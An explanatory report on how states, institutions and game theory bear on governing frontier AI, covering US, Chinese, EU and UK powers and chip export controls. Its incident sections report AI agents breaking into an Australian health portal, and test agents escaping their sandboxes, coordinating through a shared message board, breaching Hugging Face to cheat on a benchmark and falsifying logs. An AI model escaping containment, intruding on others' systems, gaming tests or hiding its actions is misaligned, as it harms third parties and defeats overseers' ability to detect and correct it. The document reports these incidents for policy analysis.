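# States, International Institutions and Game Theory in the Governance of Advanced AI

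## What frontier AI is, who builds it and why its risks cross borders

The international governance of advanced AI is the attempt by states to use laws, agreements and shared institutions to manage AI systems whose effects reach beyond the country that builds them. People who study it draw on international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Scholars have long used both fields to think about arms and trade, and most of the vocabulary applies to AI with little change.

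### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that counted as frontier AI two years ago may no longer qualify. A single general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and search a computer network for weaknesses. Many frontier systems now work as agents, which carry out a task set by a person over many steps, browsing websites and running programs without anyone approving each step. Training and running AI systems requires compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply.

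Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so any claim that AGI is near depends on the definition used. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter one, under which AGI acts on its own over long periods and at least equals the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people across almost all intellectual work. The US government has recently used that word more loosely, for AI in general. In a report on talks between Washington and Beijing, the American broadcaster VOA explained to its readers that "super intelligence" was what people commonly call AI.

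Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. In the extreme version, developers train a system that ends up with goals they did not want. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and power, so the system learns to seek them. If it is also more capable than the people overseeing it, they may be unable to regain control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among five catastrophic risks from AI, where "catastrophic" means at least 100 million deaths or something of similar moral weight.

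### Who builds frontier systems

Very few organisations build frontier AI, mainly because of the cost. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and a research staff that few companies can assemble. The main developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the best known. The exact count depends on how one defines the frontier, but these two countries host nearly all the developers that might qualify.

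The United States is ahead, though perhaps not by much. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Abilities also spread quickly beyond frontier models. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many of other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as its own at finding and exploiting security weaknesses.

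A handful of companies in two countries make the decisions about frontier AI, and those decisions affect roughly 190 other states, as Australia experienced in 2026.

### Two break-ins in the summer of 2026

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Canberra time (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account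 or password. It read parts of internal program files and obtained a list of others.

The damage was slight. The portal holds only aggregate figures on health care use, with no individual claims or patient histories, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Defence Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". But the hack was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times.

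Much of the government's anger was about the delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company told no one in Australia for another four weeks. Then, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed a mailbox where members of the public report software flaws. The government was also slow. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Government systems had not detected the intrusion.

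The second break-in was larger. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them with reduced safeguards in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out through shared internal infrastructure. They also used it as a message board, where agents working on separate tasks traded discoveries and divided up the work. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that developers around the world use to share AI models and datasets. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that there were nearly 700 agents and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

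The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already worked out the correct answer to their task from public code, but they reasoned that the answer alone was not enough, so they kept attacking. OpenAI's scoring checked only the answer, and by OpenAI's account the agents gained nothing from the whole effort.

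Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to find out about the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company had gone to the police without knowing who was behind the attack, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

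Most of what outsiders know about the internal details of the incident comes from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote their own 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had requested the analysis and limited it to the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May, before the period the analysis covered.

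Neither case was a full loss of control. OpenAI began stopping the test runs once its security staff saw what was happening, and it found no sign that the Medicare agent had kept any access. But OpenAI noticed both incidents late, and developers can't correct a problem until they notice it. The problem is also not limited to one company. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' live systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Google and Meta have disclosed incidents too.

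### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river, so that towns downstream have to deal with the dirty water. In the Australian case, OpenAI ran the agent for its own purposes, but Australian civil servants spent their nights investigating, set up a task force and planned to move the data elsewhere.

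Externalities lead even sensible decision-makers to take too few precautions. Suppose a safety measure costs the country developing the AI 10 units and prevents expected damage of 6 units at home and 24 abroad. A government that counts only its own citizens sees a net loss of 4 and skips the measure, even though it would bring a net benefit of 20 across all countries.

Two things lessen this problem. First, some of the harm falls on the developer. OpenAI delayed training runs after the Hugging Face incident, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. Second, the largest risks would also harm the country that caused them. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if an AI disaster hit everyone equally, about 96% of the victims would be foreigners, but about 12 million of every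 300 million would be in the United States. Even a selfish government therefore has reasons for caution, though fewer than the world as a whole does.

### No authority above states

Governments routinely deal with externalities inside their own borders, for example by taxing a polluting factory or letting nearby towns sue it. Australia has begun to do the same with AI. In November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted the recommendations of an urgent review and said that AI companies would have to report out-of-control models immediately and let the government evaluate them, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The announcement did not include deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported that a new regulator would accompany the rules.

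Australia can pass its own laws, but OpenAI's laboratory is in California, so Australia's leverage is indirect. OpenAI wants Australian customers and goodwill, and has said it would support mandatory disclosure. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks governments should first try enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. In September, though, Marles said the Australian government was still working out whether OpenAI had broken any.

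The European Union has a bigger market and a dedicated statute, the AI Act, but the act's reach is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the EU's AI Office opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-ins, and that lawyers questioned whether the act applied. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but a Commission official said it can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the act required a report of the Hugging Face incident but might not require one next time.

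Promises are harder to enforce between two states than between a state and a foreign company, because no court or police force above the two states can make either keep its word. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy, though they don't mean chaos. States still keep many agreements, because they want others to keep theirs and want to be believed next time. But a state that suspects cheating has to find the evidence and decide what to do on its own. When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, neither gained the power to make the other use it.

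### The security dilemma

Under anarchy, states can frighten each other without meaning to. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. One state feels exposed and strengthens its forces. Its neighbour can see the forces but not the motive, so it strengthens its own forces. The first state takes this as proof that the neighbour was hostile all along, and builds more. Both end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wanted a war.

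Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is much worse when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. AI seems to meet the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both those who want to repair them and those who want to break in. In October 2026, governments and companies were rushing to fix critical flaws that an OpenAI model had helped find in a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The AFP dispatch that reported this, The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, also covered a warning from Australia's cybersecurity agency that criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI to find such flaws faster. A government that hears of a rival's new model can't easily tell whether the rival plans to use it for attack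 or defence.

The stakes rise further if AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. States that believe this have a reason to build AGI quickly. They may even have a reason to attack a rival before it builds AGI, especially if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it against them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument but doubt that the first state to build AGI would dominate the rest.

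The security dilemma applies to states that only want to be safe. If one of them wants to dominate, its rival is right to be afraid, and reassurance would be a mistake. Much of the disagreement about the United States and China is about which of these situations they are in.

### A little game theory

Game theory can describe such situations precisely. A game has players, and each player has strategies, the options it can choose from. Each outcome has a payoff for each player, a number that represents how much the player values that outcome.

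Suppose Ana and Ben each sell ice cream from a van. Every morning, each drives to either the beach or the park without knowing where the other is going. The beach has 140 customers and the park has 60, and customers don't move between them. If both vans go to the same place, they split the customers evenly.

| | Ben at the beach | Ben at the park |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana at the beach** | Ana 70, Ben 70 | Ana 140, Ben 60 |
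| **Ana at the park** | Ana 60, Ben 140 | Ana 30, Ben 30 |

If Ben is at the beach, Ana sells 70 at the beach and 60 at the park. If Ben is at the park, she sells 140 at the beach and 30 at the park. The beach is better in both cases, so it is her dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. Ben's position is the same, so both go to the beach. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, because neither player gains by changing only their own choice. If Ana moved to the park, her sales would drop from 70 to 60.

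An equilibrium can be stable but bad. Here 60 people in the park get no ice cream, and the sellers sell less than they could. If they took turns at the beach, each would sell 140 one day and 60 the next, an average of 100. But whoever has the park today could break the deal, drive to the beach and sell 70 instead of 60. Ana and Ben could sign a contract and enforce it in court, but two states in their position would have to rely on something else, such as the fear that cheating for one day would end the arrangement for good.

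If the beach has only 100 customers, two vans there would sell 50 each. Ana now does better at the park, with 60, if Ben is at the beach, but she still does better at the beach if he is at the park. Neither of them has a dominant strategy any more, and there are two Nash equilibria (leaving aside random choices), each with one van at the beach and the other at the park. Only one number in the story has changed. Similarly, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the games that come up most often in arguments about AI, have the same layout but differ in how the players rank the four outcomes.

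Ranking the outcomes is enough to find a dominant strategy or the equilibria described here, but bargains like taking turns also depend on the sizes of the payoffs. Ana and Ben can count their customers, but nobody can measure the payoffs from AGI that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the case for racing into a table like this one and warn readers not to place much weight on the numbers beyond their order.

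## How national institutions shape what a state can do

A state's agencies, legislatures, courts and firms pursue different goals, though game theorists usually treat the state as a single player with a single set of preferences. In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Donald Trump became president three days later and told his attorney general not to enforce it. Observers in Beijing could have found evidence both that the United States wanted to force a sale and that it did not.

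The same thing happens with AI. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let it use Anthropic's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. By late June the government was letting Anthropic supply its strongest model, Mythos 5, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

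What a state can do about frontier AI therefore depends on who inside it can see what a developer is doing, who can stop a training run or a release, and who can make promises to other countries that the state will keep.

### Two-level games

The political scientist Robert Putnam described the last of these problems in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. He wrote that a negotiator plays two games at once, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home whose consent the deal needs, such as legislators, ministries or an industry that would have to comply. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this consent the win-set. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

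Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many weeks a developer must hold back a finished model for outside testing. China's leaders would accept anything from 6 to 20 weeks. The American president would accept up to 16, but the Senate would reject anything over 10, so the two sides can settle on anything from 6 to 10 weeks. If lobbying lowers the Senate's limit to 7, they can agree only on 6 or 7 weeks. If the limit falls to 5, no deal is possible, even though the president and China's leaders could have agreed without the Senate.

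A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If the Americans prefer a short delay, they can point to the Senate and truthfully say that 7 weeks is the most they can deliver, and China may settle for that. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960. But every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, so the other side may not believe a real constraint exists, and talks can fail as a result.

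Domestic politics can widen the range too. Senators who would reject 12 weeks on its own might accept it if China also agreed to punish the theft of American models. Foreign pressure sometimes helps one faction win an argument at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam argued that each policy already had supporters inside the government that adopted it, but that they would not have prevailed without the summit.

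Putnam also distinguished two ways a government can break a promise. It may cheat because it benefits from cheating, or it may promise sincerely and then fail to get the deal approved at home. For example, in 1996 Bill Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. A simple two-player model treats both cases as defection, but while punishment might deter cheating, it won't help a president who supports a deal get the votes to ratify it.

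### The United States

The main federal body that examines frontier models began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main work of testing models under voluntary agreements with companies stayed much the same. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

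A June 2026 executive order added what the consultancy EY calls a prerelease review period. Companies can, but don't have to, submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026).

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Six companies signed it, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each promised technical controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. After a White House meeting in early December, the companies committed to having the teams and auditors in place by the end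 of 2026, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). Such an audit may well find problems, but the company hires the auditor and its own board gets the results.

Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, and it has 120 days to make recommendations. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force began work in October by telling laboratories to report incidents. Its deadline is in February 2027 unless the White House extends it.

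Washington can also give AI companies orders. On 12 June 2026, it used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen the method used to find only minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

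Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic promised to give federal testers its future frontier models before release. The episode shows that the US government can take a model off the market in an evening, without a new law or a hearing and with little explanation. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

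The order controlled who could use two finished models but did not cover training. Congress has passed no law that lets an agency license or halt a training run. A president could try to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over industry, but the courts might well decide that it doesn't authorize either step.

Some of the firmest AI rules come from US states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to a state office within 15 days, and bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Other state laws cover particular uses of AI. Illinois, for example, prohibits employers from using it in ways that discriminate against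 workers or applicants. The California and New York laws will give those states more information about developers, but neither requires a permit for training. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws. As of July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* still listed the proposal as not enacted.

#### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants the AI race slowed down, puts their majorities at 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of 435 in the House. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*.

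An ordinary bill needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get their votes, because several Republican senators already want stronger rules and about four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. But Trump opposes binding rules, and the morning after the election he told reporters, "I have the power of the veto," according to The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for it, an override would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives.

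Congress can do a good deal without overriding a veto. It can attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto, or hold up nominees for AI posts. From January, Democratic committee chairs can also make AI company staff testify under oath about what their companies are training and what their safety tests found. That would let the federal government learn what developers are doing without relying on their voluntary cooperation.

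The new Congress also matters for diplomacy. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate could reject an AI treaty that Trump signs with China, or want one that he never negotiates. He can make a lesser executive agreement without the Senate, but his successor can drop it just as easily. Wiblin expects majorities in both parties for tighter export controls on China and thinks these would strengthen America's bargaining position in any later talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new curbs on AI chips and the political shift in Washington among the threats to the current calm between the two countries. Both could be right, because in Putnam's account a tougher Congress might get the United States better terms but also make an agreement less likely.

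### China

The Communist Party leadership has authority over every Chinese ministry, but the ministries have different jobs and priorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices what people can read and say online and leads on regulating public chatbots. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants a strong AI industry. The National Development and Reform Commission steers investment, and the police and the science ministry have their own interests. Seven agencies had to sign China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023.

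Under these rules, a company that offers the public a service able to shape opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC. A 2024 technical standard requires the developer to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The list of risks starts with political content and includes discrimination and commercial wrongdoing.

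Chinese regulators learn a lot about what a chatbot will say and can keep it off the market. They learn less about models used only inside a laboratory, because the Interim Measures exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public. If a Chinese company had been running the internal agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the filing rules would probably not have covered it.

China's leadership has other ways to stop a company. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a huge payments firm, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. Few people doubt that the party could stop a training run in the same way if it knew about it and wanted to.

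In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes, for contact with foreign experts. It can do research and attend meetings, but it has no legal power over developers. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members of the international network of AI institutes, including the United States, the EU and Britain but not China.

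A committee of China's legislature ratifies important treaties, but it follows the party, so China's win-set is in effect whatever the leadership will accept. That makes a deal easier to conclude, and it means a Chinese negotiator can't plausibly blame the legislature for a refusal.

### The European Union

The EU has the strongest legal right to inspect frontier developers. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 arithmetical operations in training, the level at which the law presumes a systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules on such models. It can demand documents, ask for the source code and run its own tests on a model. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and it can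 fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office can keep a model out of the European market, but it can't shut down the American or Chinese data centre that is training it. The threat of losing European customers might change the company's plans, though a government that saw the model as vital to its security could tell the company to continue training it.

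The EU is also slow to make international agreements. The Commission negotiates, the Council of member governments must approve, and the European Parliament usually has to consent. If an agreement covers powers that the member states have kept, each of them has to ratify it as well. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia, with 3.6 million people, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Member states have kept their powers over national security, so all 27 would probably have to ratify a serious agreement on military AI.

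### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has considerable access to AI companies' work, even though it has no legal powers. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and it has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. The UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth* expanded that partnership in December 2025. But the institute's access depends on what companies choose to share. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. More than a year after the party won the election, the government had still not introduced a bill, as a supporter of such rules complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

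The institute exerts its influence through ministers. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. AISI had also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

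Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans to put the subject at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. The committee brings ministers together but adds no power over companies. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government asks developers to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with testing. The only bill it mentions would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but would not limit what anyone may train in them.

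A British government with a majority can bind the country to a treaty fairly easily. It must lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and only the House of Commons can block ratification repeatedly. Britain has less control over the AI models it depends on. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, British customers lost access too, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded by talking about technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

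| | Seeing inside a developer | Stopping a release | Stopping a training run | Binding the country abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Federal testers with the company's consent; states through required reports; Congress by subpoena | Export controls, at short notice | No specific law | President, plus 67 senators for a treaty |
| **China** | Filings for public services; party pressure for the rest | Filing rules | Party leadership, informally | Party leadership |
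| **European Union** | AI Office, by legal demand | AI Office, within the EU | Very little, since most training is elsewhere | Council and Parliament, sometimes all 27 members |
| **United Kingdom** | AISI, by invitation | No specific law | No specific law | Government, unless the Commons objects |

### Can democracies hold to restraint?

Sceptics of AI agreements often argue that a democracy can't commit itself to restraint because the next government may undo it. A good example is President Joe Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and AGORA now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. US membership of the Paris climate agreement has also changed with the president. Barack Obama joined without a Senate vote,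 Trump left, Biden rejoined and Trump left again.

A president could make any of these decisions alone, and a successor could reverse it the same way. Restraints with broader support have lasted longer. Since 1990, British law has barred researchers from growing human embryos beyond 14 days, through several changes of governing party. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, signed a treaty against them in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, and no later president has revived the programme. Even in AI, the British and American institutes have outlasted the governments that founded them, though the American one no longer has the word "safety" in its name.

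The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy a veto player, and argues that policies are more stable in systems with more veto players. The American system has many, so a strong AI law would be hard to pass in 2027 and hard to repeal once passed. Treaties are less secure because presidents have claimed the power to withdraw from them without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did when he took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

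Policy can also change without a change of government. The Trump administration imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5 within 18 days. Vladimir Putin had led Russia for most of two decades when he suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. The claim about democracies holds for executive orders but not as a general rule. It is harder to know whether a democracy would keep a burdensome limit on frontier AI, because none has adopted one yet.

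### Can centralised states restrain their developers more easily?

Leaders who need no votes can act quickly, as China's did when they halted Ant Group's stock market listing in 2020. But the United States took Fable 5 offline within hours, so China's advantage in speed is limited. China has a clearer advantage in controlling training runs, because its leaders could act without a statute and with little risk of being blocked by the courts.

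Even if China's institutions let its leaders slow AI development, the leaders would have to want to. They treat AI as a source of growth and national strength, and local governments compete to attract AI companies with money and cheap computing. A ministry that pressed for a slowdown would face opposition from both the leadership and local governments.

The leaders would also have to know what was going on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Official investigators later said he had deliberately evaded supervision, and a court sent him to prison. Officials who report to a powerful leadership have reasons to hide bad news, and few journalists or courts in China are free to expose it. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because the victim published an account of it. A Chinese company might have been more reluctant to do so.

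Foreign governments also have reason to doubt China's promises. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who can lose office for backing down make more believable public threats and promises. Jessica Chen Weiss has found that China can get some of the same effect by allowing nationalist protests, which make it politically risky for the leadership to back down. That helps Beijing look firm in a territorial dispute, but it does less to make a promise of restraint believable. China could probably agree to stop a training run faster than the United States could, but it could also restart the run without a vote or lawsuit to alert Washington.

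## How states compete through chips, models and investment

The US government can make it hard for a Chinese company to get the chips for a training run, even though it can't order the company to stop the run. An advanced AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre, and at some stages only one or two companies in the world can do the work. A government with authority over one of those companies has some power over everyone further down the supply chain.

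### The AI supply chain

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip with specialised software, then sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon with light, a step called lithography. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The foundry or a packaging company then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips fast enough to keep it supplied with data. Thousands of finished chips go into a data centre, where developers train and run models.

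| Step | Main companies | Countries with control |
|---|---|---|
| **Gallium, rare earths and similar materials** | Many refiners | China |
| **Lithography** | ASML | Netherlands, with parts from the United States and Germany |
| **Other chipmaking tools** | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| **Design** | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Huawei in China | United States |
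| **Fabrication** | TSMC, Samsung; SMIC in China | Taiwan, South Korea |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| **Data centres** | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba | United States, China, with hosts in South-East Asia and the Gulf |
| **Frontier models** | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba | United States, China |

Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods or services abroad or require a licence for it. Licensing is more flexible than a ban because officials can approve one buyer and refuse another, attach conditions, or leave an application waiting for months. They can also change their approach without asking the legislature.

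US rules also reach goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can need an American licence if the factory uses American tools or software, and every advanced foundry does. TSMC would risk its supply of tools, spare parts and software if it defied a US rule. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power "weaponised interdependence". A state that controls a hub can cut others off from it, but each cutoff gives them another reason to build alternatives.

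Governments also spend money to move the hubs of the chip industry. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, and in 2024 China launched a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Subsidies work more slowly than licence rules, which can take effect overnight, because new factories take years to build.

### US chip controls from 2022 to 2025

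In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of communication with other chips. It also restricted sales of chipmaking tools. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which communicated slowly enough to stay within the rules. BIS restricted these chips too a year later, but Chinese companies had already stocked up. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

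The controls on chipmaking tools held up better. The Dutch government had never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some older equipment as well.

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let close allies buy chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, and barred sales to China. The rule also covered the weights of some models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to run it. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement rule came 18 months later.

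### The H200 sales

In late 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese buyers. A January 2026 BIS rule allowed case-by-case approval on condition that the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. By May American companies had asked to export more than 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved 879,000, according to *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent alone could buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had already listed it as a company linked to China's military.

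Few of these chips reached China, largely because of Beijing, which required its own import licences. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

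Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s in the three months to October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November it stopped these sales, including orders that Washington had approved. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Huang had been the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls. Trump helped him get the job back on 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

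### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could legally rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. The new US rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure of compute is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

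Press reports converted the limit into different numbers of chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) put it at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* put it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two figures are compatible because an H100 scores about 15,800 and the newer B200 about 36,000, so fewer B200s reach the same limit.

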